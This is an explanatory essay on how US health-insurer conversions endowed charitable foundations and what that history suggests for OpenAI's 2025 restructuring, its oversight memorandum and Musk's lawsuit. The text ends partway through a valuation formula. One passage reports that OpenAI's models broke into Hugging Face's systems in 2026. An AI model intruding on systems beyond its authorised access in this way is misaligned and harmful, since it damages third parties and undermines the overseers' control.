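# Lessons from health-insurer conversion foundations for endowing AI public-interest bodies

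## What conversion foundations are and why OpenAI is compared with them

A conversion foundation is a charitable body that holds the value of a nonprofit whose business has passed into for-profit ownership. Most in the United States come from health care. From the 1980s on, and especially in the second half of the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. State law generally required that their value stay in charitable use, and the money usually went to a new foundation. The largest, The California Endowment, had $3.8 billion in assets in 2018, according to Grantmakers In Health (2021), an association of health funders that keeps a census of the field.

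Conversions drew attention again in October 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, completed its restructuring. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, was left with about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Veterans of the fights over health-care conversions saw a similarity. But unlike the health foundations, which gave up the business, OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of it, and most disagreements about the comparison stem from this difference.

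### Why the money has no owner

A nonprofit may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it has no shareholders to receive that surplus. Its directors can vote to sell a hospital, but they may not divide the proceeds among themselves, and patients, staff and past donors have no share in them either. Using a charity's assets to enrich its insiders is known as private inurement and is unlawful. Some nonprofits, such as trade associations and golf clubs, are not charities. This distinction became important when some insurers that wanted to become for-profit denied that they had ever been charities, as Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013) recounts.

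In a conversion, a nonprofit's business passes into for-profit ownership. Ferris and Graddy (2001), in *Health Philanthropy in California*, list the routes as sale, merger, joint venture and restructuring. In a plain sale, a company buys the nonprofit's hospital, leaving the nonprofit with cash and nothing to run. In a restructuring, the nonprofit turns its business into a company whose shares become the valuable asset. Either way, the hospital or insurer keeps operating, and the conversion leaves a sum of money or a block of stock that belongs to no private person.

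*Health Conversion Foundations* (Garigan 2004), a Georgetown University working paper, gives the usual reasoning for sending that sum to charity. The public built the organisation up through donations, volunteer time and tax exemptions, and in return the organisation was supposed to benefit the public. Letting the new shareholders keep the accumulated value would give them value the public had helped create. The charitable trust doctrine expresses this idea in law by requiring a charity's assets to stay dedicated to charitable purposes whatever happens to the organisation. A related rule, cy pres, redirects the assets to the nearest workable purpose when the original one can no longer be served. A foundation suits both rules well enough, since it can hold investments indefinitely and make grants for health in the same state or town. The proceeds do not have to go to a foundation, however,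 and in Virginia those from a Blue Cross conversion went straight to the state.

### Why health care was nonprofit, and why some of it converted

Blue Cross began as a way of getting hospital bills paid. In 1929 Baylor University in Dallas hired Justin Ford Kimball, a former school superintendent, partly to rescue its hospital's finances. Kimball offered the city's teachers up to 21 days of hospital care a year for $6. More than 1,300 initially signed up, and within five years the plan had over 23,000 members. This account comes from Consumer Reports. Its publisher, the advocacy group Consumers Union, was a party to the later conversion fights and compiled the history to support its argument, but much of the account rests on a book that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association sponsored.

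Other hospitals copied the scheme. From 1933 the American Hospital Association's terms for these plans were that they be nonprofit and that nobody gain from them beyond fair payment for necessary services. It also drafted a model law that gave the plans "charitable and benevolent" status and exempted them from the general insurance statutes. About half the states had passed such enabling laws by the end of the decade. Texas went further than most by capping employees' pay at $6,000 a year and administrative spending at 15% of members' dues. Nearly all the plans used community rating, which means they charged every group the same price regardless of age, sex or occupation. Most plans also started with charitable money. Of 39 plans in one survey, 22 began with money from hospitals, almost all of them nonprofit, and six with money from a local community chest or foundation.

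The hospitals had older origins, many of them religious, which are still reflected in the names of successor foundations such as Sisters of Charity, Deaconess, Baptist, Methodist, and Mt. Sinai. Nonprofit ownership remained the norm throughout the wave of conversions. When Garigan wrote, only about 15% of the country's 5,200 hospitals were for-profit.

The most commonly cited reason for converting is the need for capital. A nonprofit can borrow, collect donations and save its surpluses, but it cannot sell shares, and in the 1980s and 1990s hospitals and insurers wanted money to expand. They also faced for-profit competitors. A commercial insurer that bases its prices on expected claims can offer a healthy workforce a better deal than a plan that charges everyone the same price, a practice called community rating. The Blue Cross plans began to doubt community rating only when such insurers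 entered the market. Consolidation was another reason, and *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* describes conversion as often a step towards a merger with a for-profit company or a takeover by one. Executives also had a personal motive, since a company with shares can pay its managers in them. In 1994 the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association dropped its rule that members be nonprofit, which removed the last obstacle inside the system.

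Garigan concedes that in many states the nonprofit Blue Cross insurers operated almost indistinguishably from their for-profit competitors, though she thinks most nonprofit hospitals and insurers did provide substantial benefits to their communities. The public lost less when an insurer that had already stopped acting like a charity converted, but the public's claim to the accumulated money was not necessarily weaker. Regulators who accepted a conversion could still insist on the endowment. The Milbank Quarterly's *In this issue* notes that Maryland and Kansas instead rejected Blue Cross conversion proposals and that a plan in North Carolina withdrew one.

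### How many there are and how large

Garigan, citing Grantmakers In Health, counted more than 165 conversion foundations in May 2003, with combined assets of just over $16.4 billion. Hospitals accounted for 68% of them and health plans for 18%. The first dates from 1973, but 59% were formed between 1994 and 1999. Assets were even more concentrated by founding year. In a slightly earlier tally of 139 foundations, the 21 formed in 1996, the year of the big Blue Cross conversion in California, held $5.5 billion of the $15.3 billion total. Ferris and Graddy put California's share at over $7 billion, more than half the national total at the time.

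Later counts are higher. *Health legacy foundations* (2014) found 306 organisations in forty-three states, with $26.2 billion in assets. Grantmakers In Health listed 303 in 2021, with almost $40 billion as of 2018. Researchers compile these lists in different ways, so the similar totals are not evidence that growth had stopped. The 2021 list also includes foundations formed when one nonprofit transferred its assets to another, with no for-profit company involved, so it overstates the number of conversions in the strict sense. Grantmakers In Health ran a new survey in 2025 but shares the results only with its funding partners and paying customers.

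The averages hide a great deal. Half of the foundations in the 2021 count had less than $54.1 million, and only nine had more than $1 billion. The typical conversion foundation is a local grant-maker that spends the proceeds of one hospital, and nobody has it in mind when they bring up OpenAI. They are thinking of a few giants, three of them Californian:

- The California Wellness Foundation dates from 1992 and came out of the conversion of Health Net, a health maintenance organisation (an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors) with 900,000 members.
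- The California Endowment dates from 1996 and came out of the conversion of Blue Cross of California; its mission, according to The California Endowment's *Our Story*, is to expand access to care for underserved people and improve the health of all Californians.
- The California Health Care Foundation has the same origin and year, and California Health Care Foundation staff describe its work as improving how the state finances and delivers care, especially for people with low incomes.

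The OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake was worth more than three times the combined 2018 assets of all health conversion foundations.

### Three tax classes

American tax law has no category for conversion foundations, so each one takes a legal form that exists for other purposes. That form determines how much the foundation must spend and what it may own.

A private foundation usually gets its money from a single source, such as a family or a company. In exchange for its tax exemption, it must spend about 5% of its assets each year (its minimum payout), and the excess business holdings rule limits how much of any one company it may own. Neither rule applies to public charities. Most public charities qualify because they draw support from many people or run an institution such as a school or hospital, and this exposure to the public is assumed to keep them accountable. The third class,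 the social welfare organisation, falls under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It can lobby far more freely, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

In the 2021 count, 51% of the health foundations were public charities, 46% were private foundations and 3% were social welfare organisations. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it has no minimum payout, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

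### OpenAI's path

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, which let it raise far more money from investors than it had from donors. Many nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit in the 1990s also did so to raise capital. After the board dismissed Altman as chief executive in late 2023 and reinstated him within days, the company began to explore structures that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. More than sixty organisations eventually joined a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to oppose this. OpenAI changed its plans after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

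OpenAI's current structure dates from 28 October 2025. The business now belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. (The California Endowment also calls itself a public benefit corporation, but in its case the term refers to a California legal form for charities.) The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company, will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, and keeps formal control, subject to conditions that California's attorney general set out in a memorandum. Investors and employees hold the rest. The Foundation has made a first commitment of $25 billion, without a timetable, for curing diseases and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, which covers technical work to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits.

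OpenAI does not describe this as a conversion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its board chair, Taylor (2025), calls it a recapitalisation and insists that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit". The claim has some merit, since the parent still exists and has authority over the company. But the business is in a for-profit company, and owners other than the charity hold about three quarters of it, which is similar to what happened to the insurers. Blue Cross of California also had a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, before its two foundations were created. That mixed arrangement was a step towards separating the charity from the business, whereas OpenAI has so far gone no further than the mixed arrangement.

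Judith Bell is one of two people who directly connect the Californian conversions with OpenAI. She worked on the conversions at Consumers Union and is now at the San Francisco Foundation, a community grant-maker. In her view, those fights established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to founders or executives, and that independent governance has to protect them. When she spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026, the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group had all but one member in common, and she described the two bodies as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She is not a neutral observer, because her employer belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and OpenAI had subpoenaed it during the company's litigation with Musk.

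In spring 2025, OpenAI invited Robert Ross, the former chief executive of The California Endowment, to join a temporary commission advising it on its charitable assets. The commission held forums across California, and its advice was not binding. OpenAI adopted its recommendation for a $50 million fund for community groups and had given out $40.5 million of it by the end of the year. The commission also asked for a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the commercial business, which is much the same complaint as Bell's. Ross later described an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company.

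None of this applies to a laboratory that was never a charity. Anthropic was founded in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Investors funded it by buying shares, and if somebody buys the company, its shareholders will receive the price. Its directors must consider the public benefit named in its charter when they run the company, but that duty does not make its assets charitable. Anthropic or its shareholders may choose to endow a foundation, and a legislature could tax them to pay for one, but an attorney general could not demand one on the ground that the company's value already belonged to charity. An attorney general could make that argument against OpenAI because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015.

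## The public's legal claim on a nonprofit's value and who enforces it

### Two rules and the people who can invoke them

The charitable trust doctrine applies from the day an organisation accepts property for a charitable purpose, so the public's claim is older than any conversion. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out what California law requires for such a trust (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). There must be a settlor (the person who creates the trust) who showed an intention to create it, some property, and a charitable purpose. If a nonprofit corporation has no founding deed that uses the word "trust", judges look for the intention in other papers. In a case over the Blue Cross plan in Kansas City, a Missouri court relied on the plan's articles of incorporation, tax filings and public statements, according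 to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), a state-by-state survey by Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that campaigned on the issue.

A claim arises when a nonprofit's directors use its property for something other than its purpose, for instance by transferring it to a for-profit company. A court can then hold that they exceeded their authority, or let an attorney general seek damages. A converting insurer usually also needs permission from insurance regulators, who can refuse it or attach conditions. In 1999, New Hampshire's regulator attached 18 conditions when it let Anthem, an Indiana insurer that was buying Blue Cross plans around the country, take over the state's plan.

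Cy pres is narrower, and Garigan defines it as applying only when a charity's original purpose has become impractical, unlawful or impossible. A strict reading makes it hard to apply to conversions, because a solvent nonprofit insurer could often have carried on as before. Blue Cross of Massachusetts, a nonprofit that had also bid for the New Hampshire plan, raised this objection with New Hampshire's attorney general, arguing that the plan could stay nonprofit by affiliating with it. The attorney general nevertheless approved a proposal for a health foundation after seven public hearings, and the New Hampshire plan and Anthem took the proposal to the probate court in a cy pres petition. A citizens' group protested that the attorney general had failed to consider cy pres, but the court disagreed and approved the proposal. In practice, cy pres determined where the money went but did not prevent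 the sale.

Few people can sue to enforce either rule. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, while trying to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. In 2005 an appeal court allowed a donor who had endowed a medical chair at UCLA to sue over the terms of the gift. The current Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, says that a suit can be brought by the attorney general, a co-trustee or successor trustee, the settlor (the person who created the trust), and others with a special interest. It does not list ordinary policyholders or ChatGPT users.

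So a great deal depends on the attorney general, who may have reasons to hold back. Connecticut's attorney general stepped aside from the state's Blue Cross merger because the insurer had helped with the state's lawsuit against tobacco companies, and a law firm had to take over as special attorney general. *Stinging the Blues*, an article in Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, points out that insurance commissioners may be concerned mainly with the solvency of the new company, and that the company gains from a smaller transfer to charity. In Georgia the insurance commissioner approved a conversion in 1996 without assessing any charitable obligation. Nine consumer organisations sued, and their settlement two years later called for a foundation with $70 million to $80 million.

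### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. The California Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, approved the transfer without requiring any money for charity, but in 1994 it concluded that the transaction had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* and Community Catalyst both give this sequence.

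Blue Cross first offered $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused on the ground that the offer bore no relation to the value the company had built up through its charitable status. Negotiations took up nearly all of his three years in office. His department hired independent consultants to value the company and to advise on the mission, governance and structure of the foundations that would receive the money. Blue Cross eventually agreed to give its full value to The California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation. This came to more than $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares, more than 30 times its first offer.

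Governing attributes the result less to Mendoza's bargaining than to the company's political mistakes. WellPoint had insulted a legislative leader who wrote a bill to make nonprofit directors more accountable for money, saying he did not understand the market. It had also annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join a small-group insurance purchasing pool he was promoting. Phil Isenberg, who then chaired the Assembly's judiciary committee, thought it "preposterous" that the executives should be entitled to the money. WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, argued instead that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance.

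The politics mattered because an insurer with political allies could try to change the law. Blue Cross of North Carolina hired a former top legislative aide as its chief lobbyist and got the legislature to consider a bill that would have let it convert without paying the state anything. Public health groups delayed the bill until the attorney general and the insurance commissioner took an interest, and the version that passed required the plan's full value to go to a foundation. WellPoint had antagonised the people whose support it would have needed to try the same thing.

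Consumers Union supplied much of the outside pressure in these years. Garigan credits it with persuading California's regulators to increase the charitable share in the earlier Health Net conversion to $300 million plus 80% of the new company's stock. Health Net had valued itself at $104 million, so by the time of the Blue Cross talks the state had already seen one insurer's first figure turn out to be far too low. Governing also names Consumers Union and Community Catalyst among the groups whose campaigns made lenient deals rarer across the country. Their influence on the Blue Cross outcome is hard to separate from that of the politicians, and because the money came through negotiation, no court judgment shows which arguments prevailed.

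### Reopening deals that regulators had approved

Kentucky, like California, approved a transaction and later objected to it. In 1987 its Blue Cross plan became a mutual insurer, a company that belongs to its policyholders, but kept its nonprofit purposes. The insurance department approved the plan's 1993 merger with Anthem without considering whether the plan held charitable assets. Three years later a routine investigation raised questions about Anthem's use of reserves, and the department asked the attorney general to seek an audit. Anthem sued both offices in March 1997, alleging that they had exceeded their authority. The attorney general sued Anthem that October to recover the charitable assets.

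Anthem responded with a mailing to all its Kentucky policyholders and advertisements warning of higher premiums if the state won. The insurance commissioner ruled the campaign "highly misleading" but took no action. In May 1999 the trial court refused Anthem's request to dismiss the charitable trust claim, which let the attorney general try to prove that the plan had held charitable assets and what they were worth. The two sides settled in December for $45 million, before either point reached trial. The money went to a new foundation for Kentuckians' unmet health needs.

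A court in St. Louis went further than the Kentucky order, which only let a claim proceed. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri had put about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1994, again with the regulator's approval and nothing for charity. When the regulator reconsidered, the insurer sued. In December 1996 the court held that the insurer had abused or exceeded its authority as a nonprofit by transferring its assets to a company organised to benefit private shareholders, even though the nonprofit still owned most of that company. The eventual settlement gave a new foundation the insurer's whole 80% interest in the subsidiary, then worth about $400 million.

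### Whether the insurers had ever been charities

Several insurers denied that there was any charity to protect. A Blue Cross plan's reserves came mostly from premiums, and these insurers argued that premiums were payments for insurance rather than gifts. On this view, any claim to the surplus belonged to the subscribers who had overpaid. Plans that had become mutual insurers could add that their policyholders were now the legal owners. Anthem denied that the mutual plans it had acquired in Kentucky, Ohio and Connecticut held charitable assets.

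The best reply is that charging for a service does not determine a charity's purpose. A nonprofit hospital also gets most of its income from patients, but that does not make them its owners. Craig Mayton, an assistant attorney general in Ohio, told Governing that the Blue Cross plans differed from ordinary insurers because they began as charitable and benevolent associations, enjoyed tax breaks, got their founding capital from the charitable world and acted as agents for charitable entities. The tax breaks answer the insurers' point about premiums most directly, because a plan that paid less tax after telling the state that it served the public could keep more of each premium than a commercial competitor.

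New Jersey's courts ruled that Blue Cross of New Jersey was a charity. In 1996 the plan proposed to become a mutual company and merge with Anthem, and both companies denied any obligation to preserve charitable assets. After the attorney general issued an opinion that the plan was a charitable organisation, the plan asked a court to declare that it was not and never had been one. The trial court ruled against it in the spring of 1997. In October an appeal court affirmed that it was a "charitable and benevolent institution", almost the same words as in the hospital association's model law of the 1930s, and the state's supreme court declined to hear the case. The plan gave up the merger. In Missouri, the Kansas City plan also lost at trial and on appeal. The trial court noted that the plan had taken advantage of its tax position and its standing in the community for more than fifty years.

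A Kansas court found in January 2000 that the state's Blue Cross plan had held charitable assets from its start in the early 1940s until 1969, when the legislature repealed the statutes that had created the plans. The court later limited this finding to net assets. The case settled for $75 million. On the court's reasoning, an organisation can be a charity for part of its life, and the public's claim then covers much less than what a buyer would pay for the whole business.

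Other courts rejected the claim outright. In Texas, where Blue Cross began, a trial court held in 1998 that the state's plan was not a charitable corporation, and an appeal court agreed in 2003. Weeks later the attorney general found a history the plan had commissioned, which described it soliciting and receiving charitable donations, but the appeal court refused to reconsider. The attorney general evidently thought proof of gifts could change the result, which suggests that the premium argument was important in the case.

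Wisconsin officials put up little resistance to the insurer's conversion. The governor and the attorney general appeared at the June 1999 press conference where the insurer announced that it would convert and give the proceeds to two medical schools. The insurance commissioner approved the conversion in March 2000 and maintained that the insurer had no charitable trust obligation. Consumer groups challenged the decision in court and lost. The trial judge declined to follow rulings from other states because, he reasoned, no other state had a "statutory scheme even remotely similar" to Wisconsin's. The court of appeals affirmed in December 2001.

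Community Catalyst writes of a "great weight of authority" in favour of treating Blue Cross plans as charitable trusts. That is too strong if it refers to court judgments. Appeal courts in New Jersey and Missouri supported the public's claim, but those in Texas and Wisconsin rejected it. Many of the victories that advocates cite, including the largest, were settlements. The doctrine gave officials a strong enough claim to negotiate with, and how much they obtained depended on their state's statutes and how hard they pressed.

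OpenAI could not easily have argued that it was never a charity, because it had incorporated as a nonprofit, obtained a charity's tax exemption and taken donations. Its closest equivalent to the premium argument would be that investors' money, rather than gifts, produced most of the company's present value. But that argument concerns the size of the charity's share and would not remove the attorneys general's authority to review the deal.

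### The attorneys general's review of OpenAI

OpenAI moved its assets out of the nonprofit years before any official reviewed a restructuring. After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Blue Cross of California and the St. Louis plan had done much the same with their subsidiaries. The attorneys general acted because OpenAI also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, a plan that became known in 2024.

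Delaware and California both had authority over OpenAI's conversion. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general by law represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that by January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity.

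In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI did not concede that its earlier conduct had been unlawful. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition from critics by saying that it was and would remain in full compliance with its legal obligations, and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

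The review also gave the two offices leverage over matters outside charity law. In September 2025 they met with OpenAI and wrote to its board about harmful chatbot conversations with children, citing news reports that linked such conversations to suicides. They reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). Critics, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wanted the attorneys general to reject the restructuring plan, which would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that the whole enterprise had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

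Both offices announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization. Bonta described an 18-month investigation in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), along with concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that safety has priority and that OpenAI stays in California. Mendoza had refused an offer and negotiated a larger transfer of wealth, whereas most of what Bonta and Jennings announced concerned who would control the company and how.

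### What the 2025 memorandum requires

The central provision of the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concerns the OpenAI Foundation's voting rights in OpenAI Group. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of stock that could vote on directors, or alter its charter or bylaws in ways that would particularly harm the Class N holder. The Foundation has these powers for as long as it keeps the shares, and its board decides whether to give the shares up.

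OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and that mission stays as it was in the certificate of incorporation. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which states the principles it will follow in pursuing the mission. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule is unusually strict for a company, but the memorandum does not define a safety or security issue, and many decisions about when to release a model are also commercial.

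A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require changes and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. A vaguer clause commits OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

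OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research, models and other services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Within a year, the Foundation must have at least one director besides Kolter who does not sit on the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. The company also needs conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations.

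The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

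A right to notice, however, is weaker than a power to approve. Kansas's insurance commissioner could forbid a sale that was against the public interest, and in 2003 the state's supreme court upheld a decision to do so. Under the memorandum, Bonta has three weeks to study a change and, if OpenAI will not yield, must persuade a judge of the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no penalties and can end only if both sides agree in writing. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI withheld material facts, his office would be free to challenge the restructuring.

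The memorandum gives no figure for the Foundation's stake and sets no minimum payout or timetable for grants. On spending, it contains only a general duty to carry out the charitable purpose in the certificate of incorporation. Delaware's published conditions are similar and also do not address spending, but they require that Delaware be notified of any significant change in corporate governance, a wider category than California's four events.

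Critics doubted that formal control would have much effect. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that "control is illusory," citing a lack of evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. A contract can preserve the board's power to act, but it is much harder to write one that makes directors use that power.

### The first year under the memorandum

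*OpenAI Report Card*, published by opponents of the deal a year after the agreement, is the fullest published assessment of compliance. It acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement on its board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. The critics object that nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. They also list contracts and talks between OpenAI and companies in which its executives or directors hold stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Such stakes are conflicts of interest, but they do not by themselves prove private inurement.

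The critics' case on safety concerns both the memorandum's terms and OpenAI's conduct. They report that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. They also say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but no paragraph states this explicitly. The closest clause entitles the Foundation to free staff and services from the company, which the Foundation has to invoke. The memorandum fixes the mission in the certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere would not necessarily breach it. A company could also close several safety teams without violating a specific term, and the dispute would then depend on the directors' broader duties to the mission.

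Official scrutiny increased after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that 15 states were seeking answers. Bonta opened an investigation and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A House of Representatives committee is examining Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at them before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

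OpenAI responded to the incident by disclosing several others and asking California's governor for stricter state rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. Bonta's inquiry matters most for the memorandum because his office is a party to it and can sue OpenAI under it. The other agencies are using consumer protection, securities and oversight powers that they would have even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

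### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the charitable trust himself. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging among other things that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit committed to open research into a closed, for-profit business.

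Musk had difficulty showing that his gifts had created a trust with specific terms. When Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. By January 2026 she had found enough evidence to send the case to trial. She accepted that a donor can sue as a settlor, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported her finding that Musk kept that right even though he gave through intermediaries. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to stay nonprofit. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

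OpenAI gave a different account at trial. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding the project when they refused, tried to merge it into Tesla, and sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he had a rival business. Their lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's money had come without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit dismantled.

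On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Claims of this kind had a three-year limit. OpenAI dated the alleged breach to 2019 at the latest, when it set up the for-profit arm. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, calling the verdict "substantive" because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical and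 said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

The verdict therefore left open whether the 2019 transfer breached a charitable trust. It also showed a weakness in relying on donors to sue, since they may not learn for years what a charity has done with its assets and may have other motives. Kentucky's attorney general sued four years after the Anthem merger and still obtained a settlement, although the claims and state law differed. California's memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected, so Bonta's decision not to object did not settle Musk's claim, and Musk's defeat does not prevent Bonta from enforcing the memorandum.

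During 2025 OpenAI's lawyers also subpoenaed several nonprofits that were not parties to the litigation but had criticised the restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, the AI policy group Encode and a watchdog called The Midas Project. The subpoenas sought documents about the groups' funding and any links to Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them as an ordinary part of litigation and noted that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Kwon's explanation is plausible for a group that had intervened in the case, but less so for one that had only lobbied the attorneys general. Whatever the motive, responding to such a demand is expensive for a small nonprofit, and in Georgia groups of this kind recovered the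 money after the state had given it up.

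## How the charity's share is valued

Once an attorney general has established that a nonprofit's value belongs to the public, someone has to estimate that value. A nonprofit has no share price, and the people who know its business best are often managers who hope to work for the buyer. Schramm (2001), in *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study of the Maryland plan written for the Abell Foundation in Baltimore, considers hospitals easier to value than insurers. Medicare and Medicaid pushed hospitals into uniform accounting, so a hospital's balance sheet is a reasonable starting point, and buyers usually pay something above it. An insurer owns little besides its reserves, and most of its value is in its contracts and its name.

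### The methods and how insiders can bias them

Book value is what an organisation owns minus what it owes. It leaves the least room for discretion, but an insider who wants a low figure can leave out whatever is hard to measure. Community Catalyst points out that when Premera, the Blue Cross plan in Washington and Alaska, proposed to convert in 2002, it did not say whether its valuation would cover the Blue Cross trademark, its goodwill, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, or its subscriber lists. In 1996 Delaware's plan agreed to sell New Jersey's plan a subsidiary for $5 million. The subsidiary held all of the Delaware plan's business operations, and the state's insurance department put the deal on hold, partly because it suspected the subsidiary was undervalued. The two plans later dropped the deal.

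Discounted cash flow values a business by the money it will generate in future. Because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, and a risky dollar less than a safe one, the analyst reduces each year's cash by a discount rate:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{CF_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{CF_{n+1}}{(r-g)(1+r)^n}$$

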